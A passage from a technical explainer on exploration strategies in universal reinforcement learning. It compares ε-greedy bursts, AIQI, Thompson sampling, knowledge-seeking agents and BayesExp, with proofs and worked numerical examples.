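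*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) describes this lack of persistence as the main limitation of ε-greedy exploration. Its agent picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps, which improved exploration on a large set of tasks. Repeating actions helps in the example above, but it wouldn't help much with a mixed combination such as down, up, up, down.

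Some tasks don't need long random sequences. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) defines a "myopic exploration gap", which measures how easily a simple exploration rule can reveal that a candidate estimate of the values is suboptimal. The experience needed grows with the inverse square of this gap, so a gap one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as much experience.

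### Rare opportunities

An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing reward forever, so it is better to let the rate fall. At a rate of $1/t$, the agent almost always explores for just one step at a time. At a slower-falling rate such as $1/\ln t$, every fixed-length sequence of exploratory actions occurs infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues also point out that some effects may be visible only at rare times, such as once every $2^t$ steps. Suppose these times are steps $2^{20}$, $2^{21}$ and so on. At a rate of $1/t$, the expected number of random actions across all these steps is about one in 500,000. A rate of $1/\ln t$ is high enough for these steps but not for even rarer ones. For any rate that falls to zero, there are steps where it is below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and with probability 1 the agent explores at only finitely many of them.

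### Random bursts

The agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011 deals with long sequences by exploring in bursts. It has two actions and a list $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ of all deterministic computable environments. At each step $t$:

1. The agent takes as its model the first environment on the list that is consistent with the whole history.
2. With probability $1/t$, it starts a burst that lasts for $\log t$ steps.
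3. During a burst, it chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. Otherwise it takes the action that is optimal in its model.

This agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps, and together they take up only about 100 steps. The bursts keep getting longer, so they eventually have room for any fixed sequence. But the coin tosses don't depend on what the agent still has to learn. Even though a ten-step sequence could begin at several places in a longer burst, the expected number of times the agent hits a given sequence during its bursts doesn't reach 1 until around step $10^{23}$.

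Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with geometric discounting, this agent meets the weak standard in every deterministic computable environment. The proof first shows that the agent eventually stops changing its model. The agent only moves down the list, because an environment that has made one wrong prediction stays inconsistent with the history. The agent can't move past the true environment $\mu$, which never makes a wrong prediction. If $\mu$ is number 500 on the list, the agent changes its model at most 499 times. The final model $\nu$ may still differ from $\mu$.

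Suppose that acting on $\nu$ leaves an average gap that doesn't go to zero. Then a non-vanishing share of steps are bad, meaning that the gap exceeds some fixed size. The agent follows $\nu$'s recommended plan most of the time, so if $\nu$ overestimated that plan, the agent would soon see a percept that $\nu$ rules out. The gap must therefore come from a better plan that $\nu$ underestimates. Following that better plan from a bad step would refute $\nu$ within a fixed number of steps, because later rewards have too little weight to explain the gap. For a discount of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, Lattimore and Hutter's bound is 23 actions. A burst gets all of them right with probability $2^{-23}$, or about one in eight million.

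That chance is small, but the agent gets infinitely many tries. If 1% of the steps between $n$ and $2n$ are bad, the expected number of bursts that start on one of them is at least

$$0.01\,n\times\frac{1}{2n}=0.005 ,$$

and such stretches keep recurring. So with probability 1, infinitely many bursts start on bad steps, and one of them eventually carries out the better plan and refutes $\nu$. But $\nu$ was the final model, so this is a contradiction, and acting on $\nu$ must be optimal on average.

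The bursts must also not lose too much reward. A burst lowers the agent's value while it lasts and shortly before it starts, because value counts future rewards. With an effective horizon of 44 steps, the bursts lower value at fewer than 1,000 of the first million steps, and the share of such steps goes to zero over time.

Lattimore and Hutter say that the bursts are required. This is true at a rate of $1/t$, but the same argument seems to work for single random actions at a rate of $1/\ln t$, which produce long runs by chance. Bursts are still much more efficient. At step one million, the single-action agent explores 7% of the time, and the chance that its next ten actions are all random and match a given sequence is about $4\times10^{-15}$. The burst agent explores about 0.001% of the time, and the chance that it starts a burst with the right ten actions is about $10^{-9}$.

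### Where the burst agent falls short

The proof needs deterministic environments because the agent discards a model after a single wrong prediction. In the two-lever example, no result ever rules out environment A or environment B. Lattimore and Hutter believed that the proof could be extended to random environments but that the extension would be messy. The proof also relies on geometric discounting, which fixes the length of the sequence that exposes a wrong model. They expected the theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than $\log t$, but their impossibility theorem covers a horizon that grows in proportion to $t$. The agent is incomputable because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. Lattimore and Hutter thought that similar bursts of exploration would make AIXI weakly optimal too, but they left the proof open.

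Bursts don't solve the problem of rare opportunities, either. Suppose the reward is 1/2 by default, but taking action 1 at step $2^n$, for any $n\ge20$, raises it to 1 until step $2^{n+1}$. Under the agent's model, the reward is always 1/2, and the agent breaks ties in favour of action 0. It can find the higher reward only if a burst covers one of these steps and the coin comes up 1. The chance that this ever happens is less than 1 in 50,000, so the agent almost certainly goes on forever getting half the reward it could have had.

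The agent is still weakly optimal. Once it has missed an opportunity, no policy can get more than 1/2 until the next one, so the gap is close to zero for most of that time. With a discount of 0.9, each miss adds only about 5 to the sum of the gaps, and the opportunities are at least a million steps apart.

### Exploring at a constant rate

A constant exploration rate handles both long sequences of actions and rare opportunities, because at every step, however late, the agent has the same minimum probability of starting any given sequence of a fixed length. The agent never stops making random mistakes, but the gap between its performance and the optimum can be small.

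Kim and Lee prove this for AIQI, their universal agent that learns without a model of the environment. AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. At each step:

1. For each possible action, a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors gives a probability for every possible return, and AIQI computes the expected return.
2. With probability $1-\tau$, AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return.
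3. With probability $\tau$, it picks an action uniformly at random, possibly the best one.

AIQI never simulates the future, but it can't check a prediction until $H$ steps of reward have come in and the return is known. It therefore rotates through $N$ separate mixtures, with $N$ at least $H$. Each mixture predicts once every $N$ steps, so the results of its earlier predictions are known by the time it predicts again.

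The theorem assumes geometric discounting and the following settings for a chosen margin $\varepsilon$:

| Setting | Condition | For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | At most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 0.001 |
| Levels of return $M$ | At least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | 1,000 |
| Return horizon $H$ | At most a share $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the weight lies beyond it | 66 steps |
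| Number of mixtures $N$ | At least $H+\log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | 104 |

If the predictors also have a grain of truth in every environment of the class, AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in that class, even if the environments are random. Kim and Lee extend the result to discount functions that decay faster than geometrically.

The grain of truth assumption is demanding because it is circular. The returns that AIQI must predict depend on its later actions, which depend on the predictors. Kim and Lee point to a known solution, a reflective oracle, which is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

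### Why a constant rate is enough

On-policy convergence normally ensures accurate predictions only for the behaviour an agent follows, but AIQI has some chance of taking every action. With two actions and $\tau=0.001$, each action has a probability of at least 1/2,000 at every step, so any given sequence of $k$ actions has a probability of at least $2{,}000^{-k}$. Any error in AIQI's predictions after such a sequence therefore adds at least $2{,}000^{-k}$ times its size to the on-policy error. Since the on-policy error goes to zero, the error after any sequence of $k$ actions must also go to zero for any fixed $k$.

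The bounded horizon limits how large $k$ has to be. In this example, looking 39 steps ahead is enough, because less than 2% of the discount weight lies beyond that. The factor is then more than $10^{128}$, so the theorem gives no useful bound on how long learning takes. The theorem still holds because the factor is fixed. If the exploration rate fell to zero or the horizon grew, the factor would grow without bound, and the prediction errors might not shrink fast enough to compensate.

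Once its predictions are accurate, AIQI usually takes nearly the best available action, given that it will keep following its own policy afterwards. Kim and Lee show that if changing one action wouldn't gain much at any step, changing a whole plan can't gain much either. The permitted gap of 0.1 allows 0.02 each for random actions, rounding, rewards after step $H$, plans longer than 39 steps, and the remaining prediction errors. Only the prediction errors shrink with more experience.

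In the example with opportunities at steps $2^n$, AIQI takes action 1 by chance at about one opportunity in 2,000, so it will discover the higher reward, but probably not until around step $2^{2000}$.

Kim and Lee apply the same argument to Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. This agent predicts its own actions as well as the environment. It is also asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal if it takes random actions at a constant rate, and the argument doesn't need the stronger assumptions in the original proof.

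A computable version of AIQI did better than an approximation of AIXI on rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simplified poker game, and a four-by-four grid. Both had the same computing time, but AIQI doesn't spend any of it planning. In these tests, AIQI's exploration rate started at 99.9% and gradually fell to a floor of 1%.

### What the permanent error costs

The random actions can reduce AIQI's value by at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.02 in the example. The actual loss is often much smaller. With two levers that give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, AIQI eventually pulls the worse one about once in 2,000 steps, which loses an average of 0.00015 per step. A more patient agent has to explore less to keep the bound at 0.02. At a discount of 0.99, $\tau$ can be at most 0.0001.

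The loss can be far greater if a mistake has permanent effects. Suppose an environment has two actions and gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent first takes the wrong one, and 0 from then on. Even if AIQI knows which action is right, it takes the wrong one with probability 1/2,000 at each step. Until that happens, its gap is only about 0.005, because discounting gives little weight to a mistake that is probably far in the future. But AIQI is certain to make the mistake eventually, after 2,000 steps on average. Every action then gives a reward of 0, so its gap is zero even though it has lost all future reward.

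## How does acting on a sampled hypothesis lead to optimal behaviour?

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. If an environment has a weight of 0.3, the agent draws it 30% of the time, so the agent tries out hypotheses in proportion to their plausibility. This is more sensible than exploring with random actions, which ignore everything the agent already believes.

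William Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933. In 2000, Malcolm Strens applied it to Markov decision processes and suggested keeping each sample for about as long as the agent needs to plan ahead. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun extended it to general environments in 2010, drawing a new sample at every step. They proved that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy with probability 1. Their proof needs a finite class of environments and two further assumptions that Leike and colleagues consider quite strong. One concerns the behaviour of the posterior and resembles ergodicity, and the other requires the environments to be similar to each other. Leike and colleagues dropped all three conditions in 2016 but proved a weaker kind of convergence.

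The two levers show how Thompson sampling differs from Bayes-optimal action. With a discount of 0.5 and a weight of 0.3 on environment A, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the right lever. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws A with probability 0.3, and then pulls right because that is the best policy in A. If it does so for four steps and three of the pulls give a reward of 1, the weight of A rises to 0.87. If only one does, the weight falls to 0.03. Pulling left never changes the weights, so even if A's weight is 0.001, the agent still draws A about once in a thousand draws and tests the right lever again.

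*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) explains that a Bayes-optimal agent averages the environments and finds the best policy for that average, whereas Thompson sampling finds the best policy for each environment and averages the policies.

### The algorithm

The agent needs a sequence of margins $\varepsilon_t$ that shrinks to zero. It repeats two steps:

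1. Draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior $w(\cdot\mid h)$.
2. Follow the optimal policy of $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, one effective horizon.

With a discount of 0.9 and $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, a sample drawn at step 100 guides the agent for 44 steps, and one drawn at step one million for 132.

An agent that draws a new environment at every step can miss a reward that takes many consecutive steps to reach. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, but the agent assigns a weight of 0.1 to an environment where enough downs in a row make down give 1 forever. "Enough" is the number of steps that uses up a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With the weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, a run that starts at step 10,000 must last about 58 steps. The agent would need to draw the promising environment 58 times in a row, which has a probability of $10^{-58}$.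 Later runs have to be even longer, so if it hasn't found the reward by then, it almost certainly never will. An agent that keeps its sample for the whole run needs to draw that environment only once, and has a one-in-ten chance of doing so at every draw.

With geometric discounting, the required run has a fixed length, so drawing a new hypothesis at every step would only slow the agent down. But Leike and colleagues wanted a theorem for all discount functions. A run of one effective horizon is long enough for any discount function, because later rewards can change the value by at most $\varepsilon_t$.

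### Why the sampled policies become good

Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for every discount function and every countable class that contains the true environment $\mu$.

Leike explains the idea by sorting the environments into three groups. Those in the first group have an optimal policy that also does well in $\mu$, so drawing them is harmless. Those in the second predict more reward than the agent can get in $\mu$, so they lose weight when the agent acts on them and the rewards fall short. Those in the third predict too little reward. If A is true, for example, B belongs to the third group. Its optimal policy is to pull the left lever, which gives exactly the reward B predicts, so acting on B never exposes the error. Acting on A does, because the right lever gives more reward than B predicts. The agent keeps drawing from the first group because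 $\mu$ belongs to it and never loses all its weight.

This argument is nearly a proof for deterministic environments. In random ones, low rewards may just be bad luck, so the general proof measures how much the environments' predictions differ.

The argument begins with the posterior weights, which are bounded martingales under the agent's own beliefs. They therefore converge with probability 1 under those beliefs and, by dominance, under $\mu$ as well. So from some step on, a finite group of environments that includes $\mu$ holds almost all the weight, and no member's weight ever falls below some positive minimum.

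Next, the members of this group have to agree about the agent's own behaviour. Let $D(\rho,\xi\mid h)$ be the total variation distance between the predictions of $\rho$ and those of the mixture, given that the agent keeps following its policy. The proof uses the average disagreement

$$F(h)=\sum_\rho w(\rho\mid h)\,D(\rho,\xi\mid h).$$

By dominance, the expected value of $F$ in $\mu$ is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times its expected value in $\xi$. The latter equals

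$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[D(\nu,\xi\mid h)\big],$$

which treats each environment in turn as the true one. The merging-of-opinions theorem makes the distance vanish in every such case, so the expected disagreement goes to zero. An environment that keeps its weight must therefore end up making nearly the same predictions as $\mu$ about what the agent actually does.

This also holds for a Bayes-optimal agent, but a Thompson sampler keeps returning to the optimal policy of every environment that keeps its weight. If $\rho$ keeps a weight of at least 0.1, the agent draws it twice in a row with probability at least 0.01. The proof counts two draws because a horizon that starts in the middle of one period runs into the next. If $\rho$ and $\mu$ differed by 0.05 in their predictions for $\rho$'s optimal policy, they would therefore differ by at least 0.0005 in their predictions for the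 agent's own behaviour. The difference for the agent's own behaviour must go to zero, so the difference for $\rho$'s optimal policy must too. The same reasoning applies to the optimal policy of $\mu$.

So $\rho$ and $\mu$ eventually agree, up to a small error $e$, on the values of both optimal policies. Write $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ for these policies. Then

$$V^{\pi_\mu}_\mu\;\le\;V^{\pi_\mu}_\rho+e\;\le\;V^{\pi_\rho}_\rho+e\;\le\;V^{\pi_\rho}_\mu+2e .$$

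The first and last inequalities follow from the agreement, and the middle one holds because no policy beats $\pi_\rho$ in $\rho$. If $e$ is 0.01, the value of the policy the agent has drawn is within 0.02 of the optimal value in the true environment.

The agent can still draw an environment from outside the finite group, but the probability of that and the expected gap both shrink to zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also doesn't imply that the agent identifies $\mu$, since several environments may keep their weight as long as their optimal policies all work in $\mu$. Leike and colleagues also derive a guarantee about the total reward the agent loses when it can recover from its mistakes.

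### Escaping a dogmatic prior

Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the belief in punishment stays at 0.909 for as long as the agent follows the policy $\pi$. Each draw by a Thompson sampler with this prior therefore has probability 0.091 of being an environment without the punishment. If the optimal policy in each of these environments soon departs from $\pi$, the agent first departs after 11 draws on average, and the chance that it is still following $\pi$ after 50 draws is below 1%. Once it departs, it soon finds out if the punishment isn't real. A stronger dogma only delays the departure, to about a million draws with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

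The probability of sampling a hypothesis does not depend on how much reward a mistake would lose. If a hypothesis has a weight of 0.091, the agent acts on it 9.1% of the time, whether a mistake would lose one reward or all of them.

Sampling also helps the agent that gave up on action 1 after a failed test at time 106. At step 1,000, a Thompson sampler with the same beliefs has about a 1 in 120 chance of drawing an environment where the switch has already happened. If the switch came at time 200, one such draw is enough for the agent to discover it.

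In games, this kind of exploration can correct beliefs that would persist in a self-confirming equilibrium. A firm that stays out of a market for fear of a price war will sometimes sample the hypothesis that the established seller would share the market, and enter. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies large enough for such agents to reason about each other, and shows that Thompson samplers converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment with several agents. Leike and colleagues note that other asymptotically optimal agents could replace Thompson samplers in an earlier version of this result. Thompson sampling gives a simpler theorem because it needs no assumptions about the discount function.

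### A path that may open at an unknown time

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. The counterexample by Leike and colleagues uses geometric discounting and two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the home state, $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent there, while $\alpha$ gives no reward and takes the agent to a halfway point. From there, the agent can turn back with $\beta$ or go on with $\alpha$. In the environment $\nu_\infty$, the path ahead is always closed, so going on only wastes another step. In $\nu_k$, the path opens after step $k$, and going on then leads to a reward of 1.

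Let $\nu_\infty$ be the true environment. Each $\nu_k$ keeps its weight until the agent tries the path after step $k$. A failed attempt rules out every opening time that has already passed, but infinitely many later ones remain. The agent therefore tries the path infinitely often with probability 1.

Consider the agent at the halfway point on one of these attempts. The best policy is to turn back, which gives a reward of 0 now and 1/2 from the next step on, for a value of $\gamma/2$. But the agent is still following its sample, and any sample that sent it to the halfway point also tells it to go on. It gets 0 for at least two steps, so its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap is at least

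$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma^2}{2},$$

which is 0.045 for $\gamma=0.9$. A loss of this size recurs forever, so the gap doesn't converge to zero.

The agent is still optimal in mean here because the attempts become rare. Suppose the opening times have the same prior weights as the switch times in the earlier example. After a failed attempt at step 1,000, all later openings have a total weight of about 1/1,000, so at most about one draw in 1,000 leads to another attempt.

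If the agent drew a new environment at the halfway point, it would almost always turn back, and the gap there would be 0.045 times a very small probability. Leike expects Thompson sampling to be strongly optimal if the agent resamples at every step, under strong assumptions about the discount function, but considers resampling this often very inefficient in practice.

### Is Thompson sampling weakly optimal?

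Publications disagree on whether the agent is weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper and Leike's thesis from later that year both leave the question open. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues credited the 2016 paper with "an elegant proof" that the agent is weakly optimal in all computable environments, but that proof establishes optimality in mean, which doesn't imply weak optimality.

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues again called the agent weakly optimal and added an intuitive explanation. The agent draws the true environment infinitely often, so it becomes familiar with the optimal policy, and it tests clearly worse policies less and less often. The explanation makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Elliot Catt, a co-author of both papers, included them as chapters in a thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The thesis abstract, however, describes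 Thompson sampling as asymptotically optimal in mean and BayesExp as weakly optimal.

Optimality in mean implies that the expected time average of the gap goes to zero, so at any late step the average gap is probably small. Weak optimality requires the stronger condition that, with probability 1, the average eventually becomes small and stays small.

For some discount functions, the agent is optimal in mean but its average gap does not converge to zero. Take Lattimore and Hutter's example with discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, where up gives reward 1/2, down gives reward 1/4, and a test that begins at step $t$ consists of $t$ downs in a row. For each time $k$, let the class also contain an environment where down gives reward 1 forever once the agent has completed a test that began after $k$. None of these environments is the true one, but each keeps its weight until the agent completes such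 a test, so the agent runs infinitely many tests. The agent keeps each sample for an effective horizon, so it can spend as many steps on one test as it has lived so far. As in Lattimore and Hutter's proof, each such test raises the average gap back to about 1/64 or more.

Weak optimality can therefore hold only for some discount functions. With geometric discounting and margins such as $1/t$, the agent follows each sample for a vanishing share of its life, so this obstacle disappears. The claim may well be true in that case, but neither the 2016 paper nor the two later ones prove it.

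### What the agent never learns

A Thompson sampler takes only actions that would be optimal in some environment it considers possible. Suppose the two-lever example, where the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, had a third lever that always gives either 0.1 or 0.3. Pulling the third lever would not be optimal in any of the possible environments, so the agent would never learn which reward it gives. The agent would lose no reward by not knowing. Leike and colleagues see this as an advantage over agents that try to learn everything, since those also explore parts of the environment they already know to be bad.

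Thompson sampling explores inefficiently when a clearly suboptimal action would provide useful information, because it is very unlikely to choose that action. Leike and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári on bandit problems where the most efficient way to explore includes such actions.

In an extreme case, the agent faces 1,000 levers, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others always give 0. A sign shows which lever is the good one, but reading it takes a step and gives no reward. In every environment the agent might sample, the optimal policy is to pull the good lever immediately, so the agent never reads the sign. It tries about 500 wrong levers on average before it finds the right one, which takes about 22,000 steps if it keeps each sample for 44 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 reads the sign first and loses only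 one step of reward.

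## What happens when an agent seeks information for its own sake?

Knowledge-seeking agents plan ahead like a Bayes-optimal agent, but they maximise a measure of learning instead of reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) points out that, in software, the two kinds of agent differ only in their utility functions. A knowledge-seeking agent would read the sign at once, because the sign shows which of the 1,000 levers is the good one.

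The idea of seeking information for its own sake is older than the theory of universal agents. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) cites a 1995 version by Storck and colleagues. Orseau applied the idea to universal agents in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), aiming for an agent that explores its world as well as it can without a teacher to give it rewards. Such an agent doesn't have to balance exploration against exploitation, because exploration is its only goal.

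### Surprise and noise

Orseau's first agents seek surprise, meaning percepts that their mixture $\xi$ gave a low probability. In one version, a percept with probability $p$ is worth $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so one with probability 1/8 is worth 3 bits. This works if every environment in the class is deterministic, because each environment then gives a single percept probability 1, and surprise can only come from not knowing which environment is the true one.

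In random environments, surprise can also come from noise. Suppose the agent that gives environments A and B prior weights of 0.3 and 0.7 also has a screen. In both environments, the screen shows a black or a white dot with equal probability at each step. Pulling the right lever has an expected surprise of 0.96 bits, because the lever pays with probability 0.38 under the mixture. Watching the screen always has an expected surprise of 1 bit, so the agent watches the screen and learns nothing. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that the 2011 agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

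Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem by measuring how far a percept moves the agent's beliefs. If the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and sees $e$, its information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new beliefs to the old ones:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid hae)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid hae)}{w(\nu\mid h)} .$$

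If the right lever pays 1, the weight of A rises from 0.30 to 0.63, which is a gain of 0.337 bits. If it pays 0, the weight falls to 0.10, a gain of 0.174 bits. The expected gain is

$$0.38\times0.337+0.62\times0.174\approx0.236\text{ bits}.$$

There is another way to calculate the same number. The expected gain equals the average divergence between each environment's predictions and the mixture's, weighted by the agent's beliefs:

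$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

Here the expected gain is $0.3\times0.533+0.7\times0.109\approx0.236$. An action is informative only if the probabilities of its results differ between environments. The probabilities for the screen are the same in every environment, so its expected gain is zero.

| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
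|---|---|---|---|
| Pull left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull right | 0.958 | 0.722 | 0.236 |
| Watch the screen | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent may not know in advance that the screen is noise. Suppose it thinks that each dot is black with probability either 0.5 or 0.9, and considers both equally likely. Watching one dot then has an expected information gain of 0.147 bits, so the agent has a reason to look. If 10 of the first 20 dots are black, the weight of the 0.9 hypothesis falls to about 0.00004, and the expected gain from the next dot is only 0.00002 bits. The dots are still unpredictable, but the agent has learned that they are random, so watching more of them barely changes its beliefs.

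(Surprise can mislead even without random percepts. AIXI's enlarged class contains environments that may stop producing percepts. In an example by Leike, action α would show which of two environments is the true one, but each of them continues only with probability 0.1. Action β reveals nothing, but the environments continue with probability 0.5. The surprise-seeking agent values α at 0.432 bits and β at 0.5, so it picks the useless action.)

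### How much is there to learn?

The entropy of the agent's beliefs, $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2(1/w(\nu))$, measures its uncertainty. For weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the entropy is 0.881 bits. A success on the right lever raises it slightly, to 0.949, because the new weights are closer to equal, while a failure lowers it to 0.459. On average it falls by 0.236 bits, which equals the expected information gain.

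Because this equality holds for every action and entropy can't fall below zero, the gains an agent expects over its whole life add up to at most the entropy of its prior. However often the agent pulls the two levers, it expects to learn no more than 0.881 bits. The example where action 1 may start to give reward at some unknown time has infinitely many hypotheses, but the prior's entropy is still only about 2.5 bits.

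The standard prior $2^{-K}$ has infinite entropy. Its weights have a finite sum, but they shrink too slowly for the entropy to be finite. An agent with an unlimited horizon may then have several plans that all promise infinite information, and no way to choose among them. Leike mentions discounting as one remedy. Cohen and colleagues instead make the weights fall slightly faster, in proportion to

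$$2^{-(1+\beta)K(\nu)},$$

with a small positive $\beta$. For $\beta=0.1$, this costs an environment with a complexity of 100 bits another ten bits, or a factor of about a thousand before rescaling.

Apart from rescaling, each environment contributes $2^{-K}$ times $(1+\beta)K\,2^{-\beta K}$ to the entropy. The second factor is bounded (for $\beta=0.1$ it never exceeds 5.9), and the factors $2^{-K}$ sum to at most 1, so the entropy becomes finite. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight, so dominance and on-policy convergence still hold.

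### Learning about actions not taken

In their central theorem, Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, which is called off-policy prediction. Bayes-optimal agents may never learn to do this.

Let $V^*_{\mathrm{IG}}(h)$ be the most information that any policy can expect to gain after the history $h$. The agent follows the policy that attains this maximum, so each step uses up part of it. If the prior has finite entropy, the total is finite, so the expected remainder goes to zero. Because the remainder never rises on average, it also goes to zero with probability 1 under the agent's beliefs and, by dominance, in the true environment $\mu$.

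Now take any policy $\pi$, whether or not the agent follows it. The information that $\pi$ would provide is a weighted average of divergences, and $\mu$ contributes one of the terms. Therefore

$$w(\mu\mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi\,\|\,\xi^\pi)\;\le\;V^\pi_{\mathrm{IG}}(h)\;\le\;V^*_{\mathrm{IG}}(h).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero and the weight of $\mu$ doesn't, so the divergence goes to zero for every policy at once. Suppose the weight of $\mu$ is at least 0.01 and every policy's expected information gain is at most a millionth of a bit. Then the divergence is at most 0.0001 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the agent's probability for any future event under any policy is off by at most 0.006, and so is its estimate of any policy's value.

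The theorem covers only what can happen from the present history onwards. If two environments assign the same probabilities to everything that can still happen, the agent may never learn which is true. An agent in a trap may predict correctly just because every action now has the same result. However, Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

A pure knowledge seeker doesn't use its knowledge to earn reward. In the example with the unknown switch time, it takes action 1 at every step until the switch comes, since skipping step $n$ would leave it unable to tell a switch at $n$ from one at $n+1$. By step 1,000 it is 99.9% certain that no switch will ever come. If none does, it never earns any reward, while action 0 would give a reward of 1/2 at every step.

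### BayesExp

Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, a 2013 thesis, combined the two kinds of agent. BayesExp acts Bayes-optimally until there is enough to learn, and then it becomes a knowledge seeker for a while. It needs a sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero. In Leike's formulation, the agent does the following at step $t$:

1. It calculates the most information that any policy can expect to gain over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, one effective horizon.
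2. If this exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal step.

The threshold has to fall to zero because, with a fixed one, the agent could leave a small doubt unresolved forever.

In the switch example, let $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ and the discount be 0.9, and suppose an exploration phase ended at step 10,000 without finding the switch. A later switch now has a weight of about 1/10,000. The Bayes-optimal agent would never test again, and at first BayesExp doesn't either. As time passes, a test would cover more of the possible switch times, so the expected gain rises towards 0.0015 bits while the threshold $\varepsilon_t$ keeps falling. The gain exceeds the threshold at around step 480,000, and BayesExp then takes action 1 for 63 steps. If it finds nothing, it always explores again eventually, but after a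 much longer wait.

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t}$$

grows more slowly than $t$ and the horizon never shrinks with time. For a prior with finite entropy, the argument has three parts.

*Exploration takes up a vanishing share of the time.* The agent starts a phase at step $k$ only if the phase's expected gain exceeds $\varepsilon_k$ bits. Under the agent's beliefs, the expected gains of all its phases sum to at most the prior's entropy. By dominance, their expected sum in $\mu$ is at most the entropy divided by $w(\mu)$. So with probability 1, the thresholds $\varepsilon_k$ for the steps where phases start have a finite sum $S$. Since the thresholds fall over time, there are at most $S/\varepsilon_t$ phases by step $t$. Each lasts at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so exploration takes at most $S\,H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$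 steps, which by assumption becomes negligible compared with $t$.

*The Bayes-optimal policy is good whenever the agent exploits.* At those steps, no policy would provide more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits over the next horizon. By the inequality above, the agent's predictions are nearly right for all policies, including the one optimal in $\mu$, so the policy that looks best to the agent is nearly the best.

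*Upcoming exploration does little harm on average.* An agent that is exploiting now may start an exploration phase a few steps later, which lowers its current value. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) treats this as the delicate part of the proof for its version of the agent. A phase can noticeably lower the value only within about one horizon before it starts, so the share of steps affected also tends to zero.

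In the switch example, these bounds limit the agent's expected exploration to 16% of the first million steps and 2.2% of the first hundred million. The agent actually explores far less.

A suitable threshold exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than time. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows roughly like $\sqrt t$, so a threshold of $1/\sqrt t$ falls too fast, but $t^{-1/4}$ works. With the weights $1/t^2$, the horizon grows in proportion to $t$ and no threshold works. BayesExp is deterministic, so the impossibility theorem for deterministic policies rules out weak optimality for these weights whatever the threshold. For the same reason, BayesExp can't be strongly optimal. If the switch never comes, its value drops from 1/2 to almost zero at the start of every exploration phase.

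The original BayesExp relies on exactly optimal policies, which generally aren't limit computable. A policy is limit computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a weakly optimal version of BayesExp that is limit computable.

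### Complete and reward-led exploration

BayesExp and Thompson sampling both keep exploring, but Thompson sampling learns enough to find a good policy, while BayesExp learns to predict the result of every policy over its horizon. If its goal changed, BayesExp could plan for the new one with the knowledge it already has.

BayesExp does much better than the Thompson sampler with the 1,000 levers. Reading the sign provides 10 bits of information, while pulling a lever provides only 0.011 bits in expectation, so BayesExp reads the sign first. Because it explores for a whole horizon at a time, it may then waste the rest of the exploration phase. With a horizon of 44, that is 43 steps, compared with about 22,000 for the Thompson sampler.

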